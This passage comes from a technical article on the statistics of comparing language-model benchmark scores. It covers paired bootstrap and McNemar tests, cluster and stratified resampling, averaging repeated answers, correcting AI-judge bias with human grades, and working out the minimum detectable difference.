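| Paired bootstrap | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| Permutation (exact McNemar) | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.9% | 2.3% | 3.2% | – | – | – |
| Wilcoxon | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Paired t | 1.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% |

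On continuous scores, the bootstrap produces too many false positives, mostly because its intervals are too narrow. The variance of the resampled gaps is slightly too small because it corresponds to dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1. The percentile interval also extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, where a t test on 20 items would use 2.09. For normally distributed differences, these two effects raise the false-positive rate to about 7% with 20 items and 5.4% with 100, close to what Arawjo found.

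Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items because of their coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true gap). On synthetic right-or-wrong data, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true gap only 63% of the time with 15 items, 83% with 50 and 89% with 100. The bootstrap's average false-positive rate on right-or-wrong scores is nonetheless below 5%.

If two models agree on all 20 items of a benchmark, every paired difference is zero, so every resample has a gap of zero and the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0. This interval is correct and leads to no false claim of a difference if the true gap is zero, but if the true gap is 5 points, the interval misses it while appearing perfectly precise. More generally, a small benchmark may include few or none of the items on which two models differ, and resampling cannot add the missing ones.

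In 2012, Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed an interval that avoids this collapse. Their method adds two imaginary items, one that only A solves and one that only B solves, and then applies the paired formula. For two models that agree on all 20 items, the interval runs from −12.6 to 12.6 points, which is much more realistic for so few items. In the 500-item example it runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, the same as the bootstrap interval. In Arawjo's simulations its coverage never fell below about 90%. He recommends it for right-or-wrong items, together with the mid-p test.

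It is less clear how badly the bootstrap does on an ordinary small benchmark. On the real benchmark results, its coverage was 83% with 15 items, 91% with 30, and 95% or very close to it with 80 and 100. The synthetic figures are worse, probably because they include so many lopsided cases. The warning is well supported for 15 to 30 items, and for models that rarely disagree. With 80 to 100 items, the bootstrap is probably adequate if the models disagree on a fair number of them.

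More elaborate bootstraps did not solve the problem. The studentized bootstrap, which divides each resampled gap by its own standard error, did worse than the percentile version at most item counts on right-or-wrong items, though in theory it should be more accurate. Its false-positive rate was 7.6% at 50 items and 19% in its worst setting.

Arawjo also wrote eight prompts for a small model that sorts customer support tickets, ran them all on 120 tickets, and treated those results as the truth. He then drew 20 tickets at a time and compared every pair of prompts. The percentile bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true gap 88% of the time. The intervals from a bias-corrected variant did so only 82% of the time, and when two prompts were truly tied, that variant separated them 12% of the time.

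Bonett and Price's intervals, widened to allow for 28 comparisons at once, were reliable, but with 20 tickets they ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets they did so in 97%. Changing the test makes the error bars reliable, but ordering the prompts requires more items.

### Bayesian intervals, and a dispute about them

Bowyer and colleagues criticize formulas based on the central limit theorem, such as those Miller recommends. In their simulations of a single model on 100 right-or-wrong items, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. If a model answers all 15 problems on an AIME exam correctly, both the formula and the bootstrap give an interval of zero width at 100%. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and which they recommend for single scores, would run from about 80% to 100%.

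For two models tested on the same items, they propose a Bayesian method. It starts from a prior, a statement of what is plausible before seeing any results. Their prior treats every true score from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each model, and the two models' results as probably positively correlated. The computer draws 10,000 combinations of two scores and a correlation from this prior. It weights each combination by how likely it would be to produce the observed counts of items that both models solve, only A solves, only B solves and neither solves. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted gaps between the two scores. The weighted draws also give the probability that A is better than B, which a p-value does not.

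In the main simulations, this method had close to the right coverage even with very few items, while the formula and the bootstrap had much too little. But those simulations drew the true scores from the same prior that the method assumes, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated them with other distributions of true scores, and their method still generally did at least as well as the formula. In further simulations with fixed true scores, the Bayesian and ordinary paired intervals had very similar coverage when the two models were equally good, but the Bayesian intervals were more reliable when the true scores were 3 or 8 points apart. This advantage matters for leaderboards because a small benchmark often cannot show which of two models that close is better.

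Arawjo compared the Bayesian interval with Bonett and Price's and preferred the latter. Across his synthetic data, the Bayesian interval's worst coverage was 89.0%, against 91.7% for Bonett and Price's. Its false-positive rate was 2.3%, against 1.2%, and it took about 80 times as long to compute. These differences are modest. Both false-positive rates are well under 5%, and the Bayesian method had slightly more power and took only 5 milliseconds.

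His other, more serious complaint is that the method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. A likely cause is the way it draws its 10,000 combinations. Fewer of them fit the data as the number of items grows, and in the 500-item example only a handful would have more than negligible weight. More draws, or a better way of choosing them, should fix this, so the flaw is in the implementation rather than in Bayesian intervals themselves. Still, Bonett and Price's interval needs no prior and works at any size, which makes it the better default for a small benchmark scored right or wrong.

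Nobody has established a number of items above which the ordinary methods become safe. Bowyer and colleagues say they used the phrase "fewer than a few hundred datapoints" in their title to avoid implying a specific threshold. For right-or-wrong items, the number of discordant items is a better guide than the size of the benchmark. Two nearly identical models might disagree on only 10 items out of 1,000, and comparing them has the problems of a very small sample.

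### When the tests disagree

Even on a very large benchmark, tests can disagree about whether two models differ. HellaSwag asks a model to pick the most plausible ending for a short passage, and has 10,042 items. In the public results that Kotawala analysed, Google's Gemma-7B leads Meta's Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points. Gemma solves 295 items that Llama misses, and Llama solves 249 that Gemma misses. At the 5% level, the asymptotic and mid-p McNemar tests find a difference (p = 0.049 for both), but the exact test (p = 0.054) and the paired bootstrap, whose interval includes zero, do not.

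The asymptotic and exact tests disagree because Gemma's lead is so close to the significance threshold. By the paired formula, the 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.3 to 91.7 items, which barely excludes zero. If Llama had solved one of the 295 items that only Gemma solved, the asymptotic p-value would have been 0.053. If Gemma had solved one more of the items that neither model solved, even the exact p-value would have been 0.049. A judgment about two models should not depend on one item in 10,042, or on which form of McNemar's test the analyst chose.

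Such splits are rare. Kotawala applied the same four methods to all seven pairs in that dataset with gaps of 2 points or less, and the methods agreed on the other six. But a researcher who tries several tests and reports the most favourable one will get false positives more than 5% of the time, so it is best to choose the test before seeing the scores.

A p-value of 0.049 is also weaker evidence than "significant" suggests. If Gemma's true lead were 0.46 points, a fresh set of 10,042 items would give a p-value below 0.05 only about half the time. Kotawala calculates that detecting a gap this size with 80% power would take about 20,000 items. The interval for Gemma's lead, about 0 to 0.9 points, is more useful to report because it barely depends on the choice of test.

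## Deciding what to resample when items are related or answers vary

The MGSM benchmark has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, so its item-level scores fill 2,500 rows. Replacing one problem would change ten rows at once. The tests in the previous two sections treat each row as a separate draw, which makes an interval on MGSM too narrow.

The remedy is to resample whole problems. A bootstrap treats what it redraws as a sample and everything else as fixed, so the choice of what to resample also determines which population the conclusion is about.

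| Unit redrawn | What the conclusion covers |
|---|---|
| Single items | Other items made in the same way, if the items are unrelated |
| Whole clusters | Other passages or problems, each with its own items |
| Items within fixed strata | Other items from the same subjects or sources |
| Subjects | Other subjects, each with its own questions |
| Prompt wordings | Other wordings of the same items |
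| Repeated answers | Other runs on the same items |

An analyst can also combine these, for example by drawing clusters within fixed strata.

### Whole clusters

A cluster is a set of items on which a model's scores tend to be high or low together. Miller compared the ordinary standard error with one that allows for clusters, using Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks. Two of these, DROP and RACE-H, are reading tests with several questions on each passage.

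| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent number of unrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

The last column is the number of items divided by the square of the ratio. DROP has by far the most items, yet it measures a model's score less precisely than RACE-H does.

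The size of the penalty depends on how alike the items in a cluster are and how many there are. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the usual approximation for the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho\,(m-1)$$

Here *m* is the average number of items per cluster, and ρ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the variance in item scores that lies between clusters. Miller's ratios imply a ρ of roughly 0.5 on DROP, 0.3 on MGSM and 0.1 on RACE-H. Even a small ρ can greatly increase the standard error when clusters are large. With 100 items per cluster and a ρ of only 0.05, the variance is about six times as large as it would be with independent items, and the standard error is about 2.4 times as large.

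Those ratios are for one model's score. In a gap between two models, pairing cancels whatever difficulty a passage has for both, so the penalty is often smaller. It doesn't vanish if some passages suit model A and others suit model B. Miller's formula for the gap can be written as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where *dᵢ* is the paired difference on item *i*, *d̄* is the gap, and *c* runs over the clusters. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring. Five equal deviations on one passage therefore contribute 25 times the square of one deviation, where five unrelated items would contribute 5 times. Deviations in opposite directions cancel.

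Accounting for related items can change whether a lead is significant. Miller's invented model Dreadnought leads Galleon on MGSM by 78.0% to 75.3%. If the 2,500 rows were unrelated, each score would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the lead would be significant even in an unpaired test. With pairing and clustering, the standard error of the lead is 1.7 points and the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 6.1 points, so the two models cannot be ordered.

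The cluster bootstrap does the same job by resampling:

1. Give every item a cluster label, such as its passage or its original problem.
2. If there are *C* clusters, draw *C* of them with replacement.
3. For each cluster drawn, take all its items with both models' scores. If a cluster comes up twice, its items count twice.
4. Compute the gap over all the items in the resample. With clusters of unequal size, the number of items varies from one resample to the next, so divide by the number actually drawn.
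5. Repeat, and take the interval from the resampled gaps as in the ordinary paired bootstrap.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong in software that groups rows by label, because the software may merge two copies of a cluster into one. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) avoids this by giving each drawn copy its own identifier. For multilingual benchmarks like MGSM, *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) keeps all language versions of a question together and compares its methods on the same drawn questions.

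Accounting for clustering can widen the intervals without changing the ranking. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks four models on their research proposals, using 1,200 head-to-head comparisons, six for each of 200 sets of background literature. Resampling the sets instead of the comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

The cluster bootstrap needs a fair number of clusters. Anglin simulated a classifier that is right about 90% of the time on texts by different people, with about 30 texts per person. With fewer than 20 people, the cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. In simulation, intervals based on a formula did better when they used both the design effect and the stricter threshold of a t test. For a gap between scores, the corresponding step is to look up the threshold using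 the number of clusters instead of the number of items. With 12 clusters, the threshold is 2.20 standard errors instead of 1.96. No method works well with only three or four clusters. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), whose test prompts come from three or four sentence templates, reports one interval from resampling templates and another from resampling items, and relies on neither alone.

### Strata, or groups that stay fixed

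SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 programming tasks. According to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), they all come from the code repositories of 12 open-source Python projects. An analyst has to decide whether to resample repositories or tasks.

A programmer who works on those 12 repositories wants to know how the models would do on further tasks from them. The repositories are then strata, groups that stay in every resample, and tasks are drawn within each one, keeping its original number of tasks. A company choosing a model for its own code cares about other repositories, so the 12 repositories are clusters and the sample size is 12.

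The two readings can give very different intervals. Suppose that half of the 500 items in the running example are mathematics and half are programming. Model A leads by 10 points in mathematics and trails by 4 in programming, for the same overall gap of 3.0 points. Drawing items from the whole benchmark gives a standard error of 1.73 points. Drawing them separately within each subject gives 1.70, slightly less because the mix of subjects can no longer vary. Treating the two subjects as a sample of subjects gives 7.0, and with only two subjects the t threshold is 12.7 standard errors. We can therefore infer something about the gap on more mathematics and programming items, but almost nothing about the gap on a third subject.

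*Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026), which tests agents in the game Minecraft, also holds groups fixed. It resamples episodes within each task, keeping the number per task the same (for example, 50). Its intervals therefore account for variation across new attempts at the same tasks, but not for variation from the choice of tasks.

### Subjects and prompt wordings on MMLU

The choice of unit has a large effect on results from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) used the results of 15 models on 100 questions from each subject. Each model answered every question under 100 prompt wordings, giving 570,000 scores per model. They compared every pair of models with a paired t test, corrected for the number of comparisons, and worked out which ranks each model could hold.

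When Neuhof and Benjamini treated each of the 570,000 scores as a unit, every model had only one possible rank, even in the crowded middle of the table. They then averaged the scores within each subject, which left 57 paired differences for each pair of models. Many models now overlapped, and three of them could be fourth. The gaps between models were the same in both analyses, and only their standard errors changed.

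The overlap comes from how much the gaps between models vary from subject to subject, not from having only 57 units. When the units were instead the 100 wordings, each averaged over all subjects and questions, the models separated about as cleanly as in the first analysis, and this held with a random 57 of those wordings.

A claim about how the 15 models would rank on further questions in MMLU's 57 subjects needs an analysis with the 5,700 questions as units, each averaged over its wordings, and the subjects as strata. The analysis by subject doesn't show whether that order is resolved, because it concerns performance on other subjects of the kind that MMLU's makers might have chosen. The analysis of 570,000 scores doesn't show it either, because 100 wordings of one question can't substitute for 100 different questions, and Neuhof and Benjamini limit its conclusions to the data at hand. They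 analyzed questions in this way only within single subjects. In virology, the 15 models were nearly indistinguishable on 100 questions, while in clinical knowledge they formed several distinct groups.

For a claim like "this model has better general knowledge", subjects seem the right unit, since nobody means only these 57. (On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, Kotawala finds that allowing for subject clusters leaves some neighbouring models unresolved.)

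Prompt wordings are crossed with the questions, so every wording is used with every question. To cover both new questions and new wordings, a bootstrap should draw a set of questions and a separate set of wordings, then use every combination of the two. Drawing fresh wordings for each question would miss the effect of a wording that helps model A on all questions at once. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its two-stage bootstrap, which does not fully account for test cases that recur across the groups it resamples. Most leaderboards use a single wording, so resampling cannot estimate how much the wording matters.

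### Repeated answers are not new items

Researchers often run a model several times on each item. Answers to the same item are correlated because they share its difficulty, so ten answers to each of 100 items should not be treated as 1,000 independent data points.

The size of the error follows from the two noises defined earlier. Let *D* be a model's data variance, *P* its prediction variance, *N* the number of items and *K* the number of answers to each. The variance of the model's average score is

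$$\frac{1}{N}\left(D + \frac{P}{K}\right)$$

Repeated answers shrink only the second term. In Miller's earlier example of evenly spread chances of success, *D* is 1/12 and *P* is 1/6. With 100 items and ten answers per item, the standard error is 3.2 points, but pooling gives 1.6. With 100 answers per item, the correct standard error is 2.9 points, but pooling gives 0.5. More answers per item would push the pooled figure towards zero, even though the benchmark still has only 100 items.

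*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran each model five times on 15 tasks and resampled whole tasks. Intervals computed over individual attempts would typically have been about 1.5 times narrower. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that bootstrapping pooled answers that are correlated understates the variance, just as applying a formula to them does. That paper had a rate based on 670 generated answers but had not kept the individual judgments, so it computed the interval as if there were only 52 answers, one for each prompt. This is a sensible fallback, though it probably makes the interval too wide.

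If the individual scores are available, one can average each model's scores on an item, subtract one average from the other, and resample items as before. Model A's third run doesn't need to be matched with model B's third run, because they share only the item. The resulting interval covers data noise and any prediction noise left after averaging, since that noise adds to the scatter of the item averages.

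### A two-level bootstrap over items and runs

Some analysts resample the runs as well as the items:

1. Draw *N* items with replacement.
2. Each time an item comes up, draw *K* of model A's answers to it with replacement, and separately *K* of model B's.
3. Average each model's drawn answers, subtract, and average the differences over the *N* items.
4. Repeat, and take the interval in the usual way.

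For a plain average, this procedure counts some of the prediction noise twice, because the item averages still contain noise from their *K* answers and step 2 adds more. In Miller's example with five answers per item, the interval for one model's score is about 11% too wide. The extra width shrinks as *K* grows. Anglin's simulations fit this pattern. The two-level bootstrap was too conservative with about three texts per person, but with about 30 it was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap, whose intervals were too narrow. For a gap between two averages on a benchmark with many items, resampling the item averages is the better default.

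Skipping step 1 keeps every item and redraws only the answers. This gives an interval for accuracy on the fixed list of items, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. It requires more than a few runs, because redrawing from *K* answers gives only (*K* − 1)/*K* of the prediction variance, or half when *K* = 2.

Resampling can have more than two levels, as in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). This research organisation estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model usually attempts a task eight times. The bootstrap draws families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and the intervals often extend a factor of two in both directions. METR does this separately for each model. A comparison of two models would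 need to use the same drawn families and tasks for both, and the interval for the ratio of their time horizons could be a good deal narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

### What averaging several answers gains

Repeated answers are still well worth collecting if the analysis treats them properly. In Miller's example, compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance of a model's score by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. Averaging can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the rest is data noise.

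The gain is usually larger for the score gap between two models, because pairing has already removed much of the data noise and most of the rest may be prediction noise. Wang illustrates this with typical figures for two models that score about 50% on HumanEval.

| Analysis | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
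| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the required gap by a third. Using both lowers it by two thirds or more, because each removes noise that the other does not.

This depends on prediction noise being the larger part of the remaining noise, which Wang found to be typical. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, he had about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem, and the prediction noise in the gap between two models was around twice the data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 but data noise dominated at 0.2, with about the same total noise. Averaging would therefore help much less at the lower temperature.

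The balance can also differ between tasks with the same average score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) estimates it by fitting a statistical model to all the answers at once. NIST's summary of the paper compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were less consistent when answering the same question again on "Formal Fallacies", a task about whether arguments are valid. Their performance varied more from question to question on "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about simple tables. Extra runs should therefore help more on the first task, and extra questions more on the second.

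In one example, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model), using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked tasks from SWE-bench. An unpaired bootstrap did not detect a difference between the runs. A paired bootstrap with one answer per task gave a z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) of 1.7, which is not significant. Averaging each task's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5. Data noise was only about a sixth of prediction noise, so averaging five results should cut the standard error by a factor of about 2.1, which roughly matches the rise in the z-score.

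Those five results came from five successive checkpoints of each model, so the comparison shows that one training run was ahead over that stretch of training but does not establish that a particular checkpoint was better. Wang also leaves clustering out of his analysis, although tasks from the same repository may well be related.

Sampling more answers per task cannot remove data noise. With 36 answers per task, the standard error in the SWE-bench comparison would fall to about a quarter of its original size, and half of the remaining variance would be data noise. Unlimited answers would reduce the standard error to about a sixth, and only new items could reduce it further. Estimating data noise from a few runs should include subtracting the remaining prediction noise from the variance of the item averages. On MATH500 with five answers per problem, Wang found that omitting this correction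 made the estimated variance wrong by about 70%, regardless of the number of problems.

Prediction noise from one answer per item can be large. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) ran an unchanged agent twice, three days apart, on the same customer service tasks. The average success rate did not change, but the interval for the change was −7.0 to 7.3 points.

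For multiple-choice items that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability the model assigns to the right answer as the score. This removes the prediction noise completely, so repeated runs are unnecessary.

Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. It estimates how often a single answer is right, and Wang gives cases where that is the wrong thing to know:

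- If model A has a 60% chance on every item and model B 90%, B looks far better. But if users can take a majority vote over many answers, both get nearly everything right.
- If model A has a 10% chance on every item, while model B always solves half of the items and never the other half, B wins on average by 50% to 10%. With a reliable way to check answers and enough attempts, A solves everything and B still solves only half.
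- If model B has a 61% chance on every item and model A 60%, enough answers will make the difference significant, although hardly anyone would care about it.

### When an AI judge does the scoring

On many benchmarks another language model grades the answers. If this judge inflates both models' scores equally, the bias cancels in the gap between them. If it scores long answers higher and model A writes longer ones, A's score is inflated relative to the other model's on every item. Adding items narrows the interval around the wrong gap but does not reduce this bias, so a false claim becomes more likely.

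Even when the judge usually agrees with people, tests on its scores can produce many false positives. In one of Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong scores, the judge agreed with human graders with a kappa of 0.81, which researchers would normally call excellent, but the tests still had a false-positive rate of about 37%.

Arawjo corrects for this with a method called prediction-powered inference. People grade both models on a random subset of the items, and the average difference between the human and judge grades on that subset estimates the bias. In its simplest form, the method adds this estimate to the judge's average over all items. The interval then includes the uncertainty from having only a few human grades. His software requires at least 15 human-graded items, and he advises 30 or more.

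He demonstrates the correction on made-up data in which a prompt asking for plain writing improves feedback by 1.5 marks out of 25 but makes it shorter. Scores from a judge that rewards length showed a change of −0.08 marks across 60 items, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. Correcting those scores with human grades for 15 of the items gave a gain of 1.43 marks, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. His software cannot yet combine this correction with repeated runs.

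## Working out how small a gap a benchmark can detect

In the 500-item example, A's 3-point lead over B was not significant. That result was likely from the start, because a benchmark of this size misses a true 3-point gap more often than it detects one. A short calculation before running the models gives the number of items needed to detect a particular gap. For an existing benchmark, it gives the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest true gap that a test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%.

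### From the standard error to the number of items

If the paired differences have standard deviation *s*, the gap has a standard error of *s*/√*N*. A lead is statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly that large, the observed gap falls below the threshold half the time, so the power is only 50%.

For 80% power, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed estimate lands no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its centre 80% of the time. The true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of items gives

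$$N = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\text{gap}}\right)^2$$

and solving for the gap gives

$$\text{minimum detectable difference} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

with a gap of 3 points entered as 0.03. In the example, *s* is 0.386 and *N* is 500, so the minimum detectable difference is about 4.8 points. A true gap of 3 points would be significant only 41% of the time, and finding it with 80% power takes about 1,300 items. A true gap of 1 point takes about 11,800, if the models still disagree on 15% of the items. (For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, which adds about a third to each count.)

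Because of the square root, going from 500 items to 2,000 only halves the minimum detectable difference, from 4.8 points to 2.4.

The formula assumes that items are independent, so clustering multiplies the number of items needed by the design effect. It also relies on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues found makes error bars too small on small benchmarks. The result can be checked against the share of items on which the models disagree, because the gap cannot exceed that share. With 100 items and 5% disagreement, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of about 6 points, but the largest possible gap is 5 points, so the benchmark can't reliably detect any gap between those two models.

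An AI judge's bias also limits how small a gap can be detected by adding items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats judges' tendency to favour particular systems as a separate part of the variance, which only more judges can reduce. If one judge's favouritism typically moves each system's score by 1 point, independently, the minimum detectable difference cannot fall below about 4 points, however many items there are. The paper's formula for a "minimum detectable difference" uses 1.96 without the 0.84, so it gives a gap that a test would detect only half the time.

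### Finding *s* before running the benchmark

For right-or-wrong items, *s*² is the disagreement rate (the share of discordant items) minus the square of the gap. The square of the gap is usually tiny, so the number of items needed is nearly proportional to the disagreement rate. The table shows three ways that A could score 79% and B 76% on 500 items.

| Models disagree on | Minimum detectable difference, 500 items | Items for a 3-point gap | Items for a 1-point gap |
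|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of items | 3.3 points | 600 | 5,500 |
| 15% | 4.8 | 1,300 | 11,800 |
| 35% | 7.4 | 3,040 | 27,500 |

Real pairs vary even more. Kotawala gives the counts for neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items. Calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, from the same series, are 1.2 points apart and disagree on 3% of the items, so about 1,700 items would be enough to detect the gap. Reflection-70B leads Arcee-Blitz by 1.9 points, but they disagree on 26% of the items, so detecting this larger gap takes about 5,800 items.

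*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests several ways to estimate the disagreement rate in advance. The best is to run both models on a separate validation set. On the leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, pairwise agreement rates on the validation and test sets correlated at 0.99. A researcher without such data can use rates from past comparisons or, failing that, assume a middling rate.

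For scores that have no simple formula, they recommend simulation. The researcher assumes a true gap and a disagreement rate, generates thousands of artificial test sets, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of test sets on which the better model has a significant lead.

### Miller's formula with repeated answers

Averaging several answers to each item reduces prediction noise, and so also the number of items needed. Miller includes this in his formula:

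$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \dfrac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The two *z* values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before, and δ is the gap to be detected. The term ω² is the data variance of the paired differences. Each σ² is one model's prediction variance, and each *K* is the number of answers that model gives per item. The large bracket is *s*² for the averaged scores.

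Miller's example has ω² = 1/9, no prediction noise and a gap of 3 points. The formula gives 969 items, so he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

There is a slip in this example. Miller says that ω² follows from an earlier illustration, in which both models' item scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Each model's variance is then 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so

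$$\omega^2 = \tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} - 2 \times \tfrac{1}{24} = \tfrac{1}{12}$$

With 1/9 corrected to 1/12, the example needs about 727 items. A correlation of 1/3 would give 1/9. The same error affects a second example with 198 items, where the minimum detectable difference is given as 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 with ten. The corrected figures are about 12.9 and 6.8.

As of February 2026, the public record of Miller's paper listed only the original November 2024 version, with no correction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) still repeats the figures 13.2 and 7.5.

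The slip makes the required number of items too high, so it does little harm to the advice. The assumption of no prediction noise matters more. If the models' chances of success are spread in the same way, but each model gives a single right-or-wrong answer per item, each adds a prediction variance of 1/6. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes about 3,600 items, or about 1,020 if each model gives ten answers per item.

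Miller says that he assumes a paired analysis, and the ω² in his formula already subtracts the covariance, but Kotawala describes the formula as unpaired. On 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, Kotawala found that the formula he attributes to Miller typically needed 2.15 times as many items as the paired calculation. This figure measures how much pairing reduces the number of items needed compared with an unpaired test, and doesn't show a flaw in Miller's formula.

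### Judging published scores without item-level data

Leaderboards often publish only scores, which do not reveal how often two models disagree. Wang measured the noise for all pairs of models with similar scores on many benchmarks and found a rule of thumb that fills the gap:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) \approx p(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the models' approximate score. The right-hand side is the variance of a single model's item scores, so the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of one score.

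Suppose two models score 72% and 70% on 500 items. With *p* = 0.71, the standard error of the gap is about 2.0 points, so the 2-point lead is only one standard error, too small to rank the models. The lead would have to be about 4.0 points to be significant, and the minimum detectable difference is 5.7 points. In the running example, the rule gives a standard error of 1.9 points, while the actual value is 1.73.

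Wang explains the rule with a simple model. Both models have the same chance *u* of solving a given item and succeed or fail independently, so they disagree on it with probability 2*u*(1 − *u*). Wang found that the chances follow a U-shaped distribution, Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*), in which models nearly always solve many items and nearly always miss many others. Averaging 2*u*(1 − *u*) over this distribution gives exactly *p*(1 − *p*). Two models with uncorrelated successes would disagree twice as often, so the rule in effect assumes a correlation of about 0.5.

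The rule can also be checked against Kotawala's counts for 16 pairs of models. The disagreement rate was never more than about 11% above the rule's prediction, but it was often far below it. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz disagree on 26% of MMLU-Pro items, where the rule predicts 23%. The two calme models disagree on 3%, where it predicts 20%, so the rule makes their standard error about 2.6 times too large. Disagreement is probably often this low because the items are multiple-choice and scored without random sampling. When models write out sampled answers, even two runs of one model disagree on many items.

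The rule therefore works for models from different developers and overestimates the standard error for closely related models. Wang notes that it underestimates the standard error on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance. On these tests, whether one model answers a question correctly is almost unrelated to whether another does, and the true standard error is about 1.4 times what the rule gives.

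This table applies the rule to benchmarks of different sizes.

| Items | Minimum detectable difference at 50% | at 80% | at 90% | at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 points | 11.2 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A test can detect smaller gaps near the top of the scale, because two models can disagree only on items that at least one of them misses, but scores there also have less room to differ. On 500 items, a model at 50% has to fix about an eighth of its errors for a test to detect the improvement reliably, while a model at 97% has to fix about 70%. With 100 items, a test could not reliably distinguish even a perfect score from 97%.

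### The resolution ratio

Kotawala proposes publishing a resolution ratio next to each gap:

$$q = \frac{N}{N^*}$$

The ratio *q* is *N*/*N*\*, where *N* is the number of items in the benchmark and *N*\* is the number needed to detect, with 80% power, a true gap as large as the observed one. He calls a pair resolved when *q* is at least 1. In the running example, *q* is 500/1,300, or 0.38.

Calling a pair resolved only when *q* reaches 1 is stricter than requiring significance at the 5% level. It amounts to requiring a p-value of about 0.005, because the gap must be 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. Since *q* grows with the square of the gap, any result at the edge of significance has a *q* of (1.96/2.80)² = 0.49. For example, Gemma-7B's lead over Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag had a p-value of 0.049 by the asymptotic McNemar test, but *N*\* is 20,255 and the benchmark has 10,042 items, so *q*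 is about one half.

Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, *q* adds no information beyond the p-value. But readers may find *q* easier to interpret, because "This benchmark has half the items it would need" is harder to misread than "p = 0.049".

He also checked that *N*\* items give 80% power. For three pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard with gaps of 6 to 10 points, he repeatedly drew *N*\* items from the real results and ran McNemar's test. The difference was significant in 80% to 83% of the draws. This confirms the arithmetic, but it does not show that the observed gap is close to the true one, because the draws came from the observed results.

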